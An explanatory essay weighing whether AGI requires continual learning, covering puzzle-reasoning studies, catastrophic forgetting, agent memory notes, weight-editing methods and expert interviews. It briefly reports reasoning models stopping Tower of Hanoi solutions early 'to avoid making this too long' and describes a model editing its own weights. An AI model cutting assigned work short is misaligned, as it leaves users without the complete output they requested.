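*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the test's design caused the collapse. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures by the models. On Tower of Hanoi, some models identified the pattern and stopped early, in one case "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he had run too few trials to draw strong statistical conclusions.

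The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most of their result survives. Lawsen estimated that the models had room to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, yet they were failing at about eight. In an eight-disk puzzle, they typically made their first wrong move after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before they could have run out of space.

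Lawsen's test, which asks for a program, doesn't show whether a model can carry out 255 moves correctly, because the program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. Writing a program is still the sensible way to solve the puzzle, and a person would do the same. Lawsen's test is more useful for practical work, while Apple's is better for testing whether a model can follow a long procedure and catch its own slips.

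Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) settled part of the argument in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by repeating two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

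They also had two copies of the model solve Tower of Hanoi together, taking turns and sharing a memory of the moves so far. This made performance worse, and the pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials, the models made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. They kept doing this even though the shared memory contained evidence that it wasn't working, which is the clearest example of what Tworek means by being stuck.

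### How newer models do

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Few programs of that size work the first time, so the models must recover from many mistakes along the way. This weakens the claim in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), which took the Apple study as proof that reasoning models could not reliably go beyond what they had seen in training.

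However, long puzzles remained difficult into 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, and again reported that performance collapsed once solutions became too long for a model to track. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) used logic puzzles that people solve on paper, and models from before late 2024 solved almost none. With a medium amount of thinking, GPT-5 solved 6.0%, GPT-5.1 7.7% and GPT-5.2 9.3%. The best model in the study solved 27.0% when asked for the answer directly.

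GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many of these puzzles at its highest thinking setting as it did with no thinking, although 35% of requests at the highest setting failed for technical reasons before the model could answer. Both studies predate OpenAI's Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, so their scores show how fast models were improving in early 2026 but don't set a limit on what models can do now.

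Tworek's complaint about recovery is now much weaker than his complaint about retention. Each generation of models gets further before getting stuck, and much of that improvement comes from the training that produced reasoning models. But the models still don't carry lessons from one task to the next.

### A fragile process

Tworek also called AI training a "fundamentally fragile process", in contrast to human learning, which he considers robust and self-stabilising. The Decoder connects this remark to the Apple study, but that study tested finished models and has little to do with the stability of training.

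Yu and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with standard GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and they needed several changes to reach 50%. They warned that small differences in data or settings can grow during training until the results are quite different, and that carefully reasoned improvements often don't work as expected. The model's scores on its training problems also did not reliably predict its scores on new ones.

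One of the researchers' problems was that the training program cut off and penalised any attempt that ran too long, even when the reasoning was sound, so the model was learning to avoid good work. When they left those attempts out of the updates, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. A person who ran out of time in an exam would know that this didn't make their method wrong, but GRPO uses only the score.

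But fragile training can still work. Yu and colleagues beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps after finding the right settings, and OpenAI kept getting better results as it increased the computing power for o3's reinforcement learning about tenfold. Tworek's comparison also overstates how well people learn from failure, since they can practise a bad golf swing for thirty years without fixing it.

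This fragility matters more for the kind of model Tworek wants. Yu and colleagues tracked answer length, scores and the variety of attempts throughout training to tell when a run was going wrong. A model that changed its weights after every failure at work would need a way to detect such problems itself, or it could learn the wrong lesson and carry it into later tasks.

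## How can a model keep learning, and how well does it work?

A model that kept training after release could also lose what it already knew. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

Developers have three main ways to let a model keep learning. They can save lessons as text without changing the weights, change only a small part of the weights, or change how the model learns, for example by having it produce its own training material. Products rely mostly on saved text. Research on changing weights has made progress, but mainly in small models.

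### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Suppose a network predicts the bill in a café using two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a cake. It is trained only on orders and their totals. Its first task is to learn that a coffee and a cake together cost 6. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 3 and the prediction is right.

The second task is to learn that a coffee alone costs 4. A standard training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input:

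$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Here $y$ is the real bill, $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction, $x_i$ is the number of items of type $i$ in the order, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The order contains no cake, so only the coffee weight changes, from 3 to 4. The network now gets the second task right but predicts 7 for a coffee and a cake. It has forgotten the first task, even though weights of 4 and 2 would have solved both.

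Developers can limit the damage by penalising changes to the weights. If the penalty stops the coffee weight at 3.5, both predictions are wrong by 0.5. If it stops the weight at 3.25, the error is 0.75 on the new task and 0.25 on the old one. As long as the cake weight stays at 3, the two errors add up to 1, so the network can only get better at one task by getting worse at the other. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off.

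Replay, which means practising the old task again, avoids the trade-off in this example. If the network alternates between the two bills and fully corrects its error each time, its error on the old bill falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and the weights approach 4 and 2.

Replay also works in real language models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that mixes a little of the old training text into the new and adjusts the size of the training steps. The method let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn from new text with almost no loss on the old. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, is therefore too pessimistic when it says that developers have to retrain a model on everything it has already learned.

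But replay gets harder as a model gains experience, because it has more to rehearse. It also requires the old data, which people who adapt someone else's model often don't have.

### Is the old knowledge really gone?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested how well a model keeps individual facts in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B on twenty of them, one after another. Then they asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating the same sentence, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and consequences.

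How well the model remembered an early fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. After training on ten more facts, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the early fact if the later training was repetitive, and 44% to 48% if it was varied. How the researchers had taught the early fact made no clear difference.

Even the varied training damaged the model's other abilities. Its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on only twenty facts. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, though, so ordinary new information may be easier to add. The repetitive training changed the weights more than the varied training did, which may partly explain its poor result.

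The model retained much of what it seemed to forget. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which it answered every question wrongly after the repetitive training. Training had made the original statement of each fact more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. About two thirds of the model's wrong answers mentioned something it had learned later.

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained models on 5 to 15 tasks in sequence. They then retrained only each model's output layer, which turns the network's internal results into words. For models that had used replay or a related method, this closed 96% to 99% of the gap with a model trained on all the tasks together. It closed about three quarters of the gap for models that had not. Retraining the output layer requires examples of the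 old tasks, so these figures measure how much knowledge can be recovered, not how well the models would perform in use.

Preventing forgetting may be easier than reversing it. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output weights for words that rarely appear in the new training text. A small change to the training rule prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, while editing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

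### Saving lessons as text

Saving lessons as notes avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights never change. Before each task, the software usually searches for the notes closest in meaning to the new request and adds them to the context. Systems such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex already let models keep notes and reusable instructions.

Notes can help a great deal when an agent repeats similar work. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested agents that control robots on four tasks requiring precise movements. An agent with a fixed memory of the task succeeded 15.0% of the time, while one that also updated its written lessons after every attempt succeeded 47.5% of the time. In a related test that counted only the last five attempts in each series, the success rates were 35% with the fixed memory and 95% with updated lessons. When the agent had to judge for itself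 whether it had succeeded, it still reached 80%.

A model that keeps notes can learn from failure in a fairly strong sense, but this depends on the notes being good. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", in which Claude rereads records of past sessions between tasks, corrects its notes and reorganises them. In Anthropic's test on the video game Pokémon Red, Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept returning to a route it had already covered. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), Claude got past the obstacle after dreaming corrected the note, while a version with the faulty notes never did.

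About 10,000 steps into the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files of notes and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had about ten files and four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, so its tidier notes may have had little to do with its success. In a test on questions that required several documents, Claude scored 87% with a knowledge base it had built and 73% with an ordinary document search.

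*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models benefited less from their notes when told to record only their failures. This bears directly on Tworek's emphasis on failure. It makes sense, because a list of mistakes rules out some approaches without showing which one to use.

Notes can also interfere with each other, much as tasks do when they share weights. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair several kinds of faulty code over 12 rounds. Lessons from one kind of repair often hurt the agent's performance on another. When the agent saw only the lessons for the current kind, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, an agent that used all its lessons for every task did slightly worse than one that never saved any.

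The best way to keep notes also depends on the kind of task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared a simple search for the most similar past task with several methods that turn past attempts into general advice. The advice could work better for tasks on websites, but several of the methods did worse than the search when the agent had to use software tools.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the most demanding recent test of agents on long professional projects. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a computer chip, then uses that list in later assignments to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. The researchers kept all weights fixed but let the agents carry notes from task to task.

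The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. The scoring is harsh because an agent has to meet every requirement, about 27 per assignment, and any assignment it doesn't reach counts as a failure. The scores also reflect both general ability and learning. The researchers acknowledge that to measure what the notes contributed, they would need to rerun the same agents, erasing the notes before each task.

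The software around the model mattered, though. With feedback, six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments when run in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. Better software can therefore produce large gains without changing the weights, although some of the difference may come from things other than memory.

### Changing a few weights

If two tasks use different weights, learning one can't damage the other. This is the idea behind methods that change only a small part of the model.

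The most widely used method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ 16 rows and 4,096 columns. $W$ contains about 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models in this way, according to Transformer. But the model applies the correction to everything it reads, so a correction trained on one subject can still affect all the others.

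In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) confined the changes more tightly. They replaced one of the feed-forward networks in a transformer with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, like those in linear attention. For each piece of text, the model finds the 32 slots whose keys fit best and reads their values, four times in parallel with different sets of keys.

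Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge, and overwriting those would do widespread damage. The researchers therefore looked for slots that the new material used often and ordinary text used rarely. They gave each slot $i$ a score:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads the slot while processing the new material, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches for which the model reads the slot. Search engines use a similar formula to find the words that best characterise a document.

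Suppose two slots each account for 0.4% of the reads. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary batches read the first slot, its score is 0.004 × log(1,001/11), or about 0.018. If all 1,000 read the second, its score is zero. Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and measured its score on a separate set of general questions. That score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% when they trained only the selected slots. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the selected slots as with the other methods, so the smaller drop wasn't a result of learning less.

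An 11% loss is much better than 89%, but a model that kept learning for years would encounter far more than a thousand facts. Lin and colleagues also point out that retrieving saved text is already a natural solution for facts. They are more interested in coding and reasoning, where the right lesson is hard to look up, but they haven't tested their method on either.

The original version needs a model built with memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that are already pretrained. It again reports little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

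### Letting the model teach itself

A good example in the context can make a model much better at a task, but the improvement disappears with the context. Self-distillation tries to move it into the weights by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher also sees an expert's demonstration $c$. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how probable it considers each possible next piece of text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

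$$\sum_t \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before position $t$, and $v$ runs over the possible next pieces of text. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities at every position. Because the formula compares the student with the teacher on every piece of text, the student can learn far more from a wrong answer than it would from the single score of 0 given in ordinary reinforcement learning.

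In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, three skills in sequence: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and reasoning about medical cases. The model kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary finetuning, in which a model imitates the demonstrations directly, it began to lose each skill as soon as it started learning another.

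They also taught it about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary finetuning. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, such as which countries had needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary finetuning.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computing power as ordinary finetuning and did not eliminate forgetting. It also needs a model that is good at learning from its context. It did worse than ordinary finetuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four percentage points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion.

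This may explain why O'Neill and colleagues got the opposite result with their invented facts. Their 4-billion-weight model kept 27% to 31% of earlier facts with this kind of self-distillation, and 46% after ordinary training on varied examples. A small model may be a poor teacher, especially for facts that contradict what it has already learned.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting in models that process images and text. Some researchers had hoped that reinforcement learning would prevent forgetting altogether because it trains a model on its own attempts.

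Self-distillation has a more basic limit for Tworek's purposes, because someone has to provide the demonstration. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, the teacher has no information that the student lacks.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write out some of its implications and train on what it had written. They then tested the model on questions about the passage without showing it the text, and used reinforcement learning to favour material that led to better scores. A 7-billion-weight model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

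In a more radical experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. The model could also see its graded answers and run itself. In the main result, as Faisal describes it in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), the model found that many of its wrong answers to mathematics problems had run out of space before they were finished. It identified an internal pattern that distinguished these answers from finished ones and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

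Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper could mark a major turning point. The paper describes a striking case of a model diagnosing its failures and changing itself in response. But the edit corrected one general bad habit, and a model that learned on the job would have to add many separate lessons without damaging earlier ones.

### Changing the learning rule

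Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones. Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth task, about the same as a much simpler network.

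Continual backpropagation regularly resets a small number of a network's least useful units to random values to preserve its ability to learn. Networks trained this way continued to learn well, though they were tiny compared with language models. The result matters for any system meant to learn for years, because protecting old knowledge is not enough if the network can no longer learn anything new.

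Google has changed the design of the model itself. Titans, which it published in December 2024, adds a small memory network that keeps changing its own weights as it reads, while the main model stays fixed. In a simplified form, the memory $M$ stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$ like this:

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha)\,M_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the real value and what the memory predicted. It works like the error in the café example: the more surprising the information, the more the memory changes. The factor $\alpha$ makes old contents fade, which frees up room but also loses information by design. By contrast, the simplest form of linear attention adds every new item, whether or not it is surprising.

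Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea by changing some weights quickly to take in new information and others slowly to preserve older knowledge. Google's test model, HOPE, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and beat comparable standard transformers on several benchmarks.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic conditions. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the design would be enough by itself. Nested Learning is closer than the other methods to the kind of new architecture Tworek wants, but the evidence for it is among the weakest.

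### Notes or weights?

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Amazon researchers, has the best direct comparison between retrieving notes and training the model. The benchmark covers eight users, each with more than a hundred conversations with an assistant, and asks 1,438 questions about what the users had said. One version of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, answered using the five most relevant notes. Another used self-distillation to train a separate LoRA correction for each user, then answered without notes.

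| Type of question | Retrieved notes | Changed weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 33.8% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| Conflicts with what the user said | 58.6% | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Facts that changed over time | 26.6% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| Several facts combined | 10.1% | 24.1% | 36.7% |
| Applying facts to new situations | 22.5% | 44.1% | 53.4% |
| Things the user never mentioned | 89.1% | 81.7% | 99.4% |
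| All questions | 47.8% | 59.9% | 66.1% |

Changing the weights worked clearly better than keeping notes while the information was fresh, but after roughly twenty conversations, notes worked better. When the researchers asked the same questions 80 conversations later, accuracy had fallen to 32.4% with changed weights but only to 40.1% with notes, because software can find an old note almost as easily as a new one.

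Notes also make it easier to recognise that information is missing. A search that finds nothing relevant is a good reason to say "I don't know", while a model that relies on its weights may invent a plausible answer. The model in this study invented specific salaries and body weights for users who had never mentioned them. It could refuse only because its training included unanswerable questions, without which its accuracy on things the user had never mentioned fell from 88% to 1%.

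The combined version first answers from its weights. The software then searches the notes for both the question and the answer, and a checker decides whether the notes support the answer. If they don't, the original model writes a new answer from the notes. This method kept 38% of the first answers and raised the overall score to 66.1%. Fang and colleagues had also tried to predict from the question alone whether notes or weights would do better, but this hardly worked.

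Training takes more computation than saving a note, but each later question takes less because the model has less to read. The researchers estimate that it would take on the order of 100,000 questions to make up the difference. Training is therefore a poor way to store one person's dinner preferences, but a better way to store knowledge that thousands of people use.

The study partly supports both sides of the disagreement between Tworek and Pachocki. Changing the weights gave the model something that retrieval did not, as Tworek would expect. But the advantage over putting the saved notes into the context shrank from 9.4 percentage points in a 4-billion-weight model to 8.0 at 9 billion and 1.2 at 27 billion. Larger models seem to make much better use of what they read, which is Pachocki's reason for relying on context. However, the questions were about personal facts, and Tworek is more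 concerned with skills, for which written notes are probably less useful.

None of these experiments on changing weights used a model with more than 27 billion weights. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion, and it is hard to guess how well the methods would work at that size. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, but Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more.

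## Is continual learning necessary for AGI?

Nobody has shown that a model as large as today's leading ones can keep learning by updating its weights without serious losses. That matters a great deal if Tworek is right that AGI needs continual learning, but much less if a model with fixed weights and good notes can do the same work. Results from 2026 suggest that models can often get past obstacles without changing their weights when there is a clear test of success. Tworek's case is stronger for jobs that take people months to learn and leave little written record.

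### Tworek's argument

Tworek said he wouldn't speak of AGI until models can "work themselves through difficulties and get unstuck on solving a problem", as The Decoder quotes him. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A generally intelligent system can get unstuck on a hard problem by itself.
2. Current models cannot do this reliably.
3. Current models are therefore not AGI, and they won't be until they can.

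The conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish that continual learning is necessary. A model might get unstuck by writing down what failed and trying something else, without changing its weights. For the argument to support his research plans, Tworek must also assume that models won't reliably get unstuck without lasting learning from experience. He came close to saying so in the Core Memory interview, where, according to The Decoder, he argued that models will remain limited as long as they don't learn directly from data.

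The claim that general intelligence includes getting unstuck is about what the term means, so no experiment can refute it. Whether models get unstuck, and whether lasting learning would help them, are questions of fact.

The standard for general intelligence also has to be one that people can meet. Tworek said that "intelligence always finds a way," but mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and nobody has concluded that they lack general intelligence. A fairer test is whether a model gets unstuck about as often as a capable person with the same time and tools.

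Tworek's assumption about lasting learning becomes more plausible as problems take longer to solve. Every failed attempt at an hour-long problem fits in the model's context, but a year of attempts may not. A person who finishes a year-long project has also usually become better at the work.

By January 2026, Tworek no longer thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would be enough for AGI. He thought AGI would also require continual learning and multimodal perception, which means taking in images and sound as well as text. He still thought AGI would probably arrive by 2029, so he must have expected researchers to solve both problems by then.

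### A mind that can learn any job

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, would include learning in the definition of AGI. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2025, he said the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then made models better at almost everything at once, which encouraged people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job.

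Sutskever thinks this picture goes too far, because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People lack an enormous amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

If we accept this definition, it follows that continual learning is necessary. His factual claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" is more interesting. He means that what they learn from one task helps them less with others. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career.

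He also described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Like the two copies of Gemini that went back and forth in Tower of Hanoi, the model repeats its failures even though the record of them is in its context.

One possible explanation for people's advantage is that evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He infers that people have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. He also acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

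Sutskever thinks people have a good value function, among other advantages. A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. It could show after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless, and training could immediately make the model less likely to choose that approach again. A teenager learning to drive constantly senses how badly it is going, and needs only about ten hours of practice. Sutskever thinks a value function would mainly save computing power, since a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He considers poor generalisation the deeper problem.

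Richard Sutton goes further: he thinks no amount of preparation could be enough. He and Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital about their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. A model can only approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting to the parts it encounters. Sutton considers language models an amazing breakthrough, but estimates that skilful use of language is only about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

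The argument gives good reason to think that a general intelligence must keep updating, but not that it must update its weights. A note that says "the office has moved" can update a model without changing its weights. Javed's best example is the skill of walking. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine a written note teaching them to do that.

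### Could knowledge and a long context be enough?

Sutskever says that people learn because they know so little, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that a model might know so much that it has less need to learn. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that models already know more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics. They also learn from their context, which he compared to a weaker and shorter version of learning on the job.

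Amodei said these two things "may just be enough" to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center". He wasn't certain, but he thought they would get most of the way there. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, so his position doesn't assume that it is impossible or useless.

Amodei also has an answer to Sutton. He admits it is a puzzle that models need trillions of pieces of text in pretraining, far more than any person reads, but he thinks this probably doesn't matter. A model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning.

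Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. A new employee might need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual, because the code itself records much of what a programmer needs to know.

Patel's own example is video editing. Over several months, his editors learn what he and his audience like. Models do perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but he has no way to help them improve over time as he would with an employee. Patel (2025) had made the same argument in an essay the previous June, after spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for such work. He concluded that large companies hadn't done more with language models because the models couldn't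 improve as employees do, not because management was timid.

Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model could study the earlier interviews, edit history and viewer comments, and ask the staff questions. That would work well for preferences that have left a trace. But people often can't explain why they prefer one version to another, and an editor may learn what they prefer only by proposing cuts and seeing which ones they reject.

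A rough calculation shows how much context a six-month job might need. Suppose an employee reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 125 working days, and each token, or piece of text, is about three quarters of a word. The total is

$$\frac{125 \times 8 \times 60 \times 250}{0.75} = 20 \text{ million tokens}$$

A context of one million tokens, the length Amodei mentioned, would hold just over six days of this reading. With full attention, a context 20 times longer requires about 400 times as many comparisons between tokens. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mostly because the chips must store a detailed record of everything the model has read. Patel was less optimistic. He noted that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo but much less since, and that people find models get worse when the context is very long.

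The calculation probably overstates the need, because nobody remembers every word they read at work. Good notes could be a tiny fraction of the length of the original material, but choosing what to keep is a large part of learning a job.

Pachocki's reliance on context raises a different difficulty for Tworek. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki said that even when a problem has a clear test of success, it may be very unclear what to do on the first day of a year's work. Models therefore have to learn to judge partial progress. In the rougher transcript in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki adds that success on long tasks depends largely on models becoming intelligent enough to recognise whether they are making progress.

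This is close to Sutskever's value function, though the two men disagree about how far current methods can go. It also suggests that a model could get unstuck without continual learning. Training before release could teach it to detect when an approach is failing and abandon it, without any later change to its weights. If that works well enough, Tworek could be right that AGI must be able to get unstuck but wrong that it needs continual learning to do so.

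In 2025, Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that AGI rests on existing methods: transformer language models, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, and steadily better multimodal abilities. He expects people looking back from 2035 to find no other fundamental idea. Continual learning is the only item on Tworek's list that is missing from McGrew's.

McGrew bases his view on OpenAI's history. In 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, he and his colleagues could see that they needed more pretraining, models that handled images, and eventually models that used a computer. They began to develop reasoning in earnest in 2021. Most of the progress since then came from years of difficult work on ideas they already had. McGrew said he rather hoped he was wrong, because that would be more fun. His evidence comes from one programme that succeeded, and a good record over five years is limited evidence about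 the next ten.

Greg Brockman was just as confident in spring 2026. He told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just given up video generation to concentrate on those models, so Brockman had a commercial interest in making this claim. Tworek, who argued the opposite, also had a commercial interest in his position.

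*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises a practical objection: what happens to learning on the fly when "the model resets every two months"? Each time a company replaces its model, it loses whatever the old one learned in its weights, unless someone finds a way to transfer it. Written notes can move to the new model. Frequent replacement also keeps general knowledge fairly current, but it does much less for private knowledge, such as how one hospital schedules its operations, which may never appear in any new model's training data.

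### What the results of 2026 show

Four results from later in 2026 test Tworek's complaint about learning from failure, although none of the researchers intended this. The results differ in whether the model recovered from mistakes during a task, whether it applied a lesson to another task, and how much people helped it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive. Alpöge guided the approach at first, and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The original proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Even at ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, far too many to fit in a context of one million. Claude must have worked on the proof in parts and stored the finished parts outside its context.

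Many attempts surely failed on the way to a proof of that length, and Lean would have rejected every faulty step. This is strong evidence that Claude can recover from failure within a task, though it may have been Alpöge who got the project unstuck early on. The finished parts of the proof also served as a memory, since Claude could use each intermediate result it had proved for the rest of the project without any change to its weights. Patel's remark about code applies here too, because the record of what people have worked out in mathematics is unusually complete.

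OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts involved much less guidance, since the model usually got only one prompt per problem. It was given problems that people had left unsolved, and it solved or advanced 372 of them, or about 9%. About 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proof code, according to *and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

The count doesn't show how often the model recovered from a failed approach, because some solutions may have come from its first idea. It also doesn't show whether solving one problem helped with the next. A mathematician who made progress on 372 problems would be much better at mathematics by the end. To test whether the model improved too, OpenAI would have to give it related problems in sequence, let it keep what it had learned, and compare its results with those of a copy that started afresh each time.

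The attack on HAWK is a clearer case of persistence on one problem. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving a key strength of 128 bits reduces an attacker's work from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

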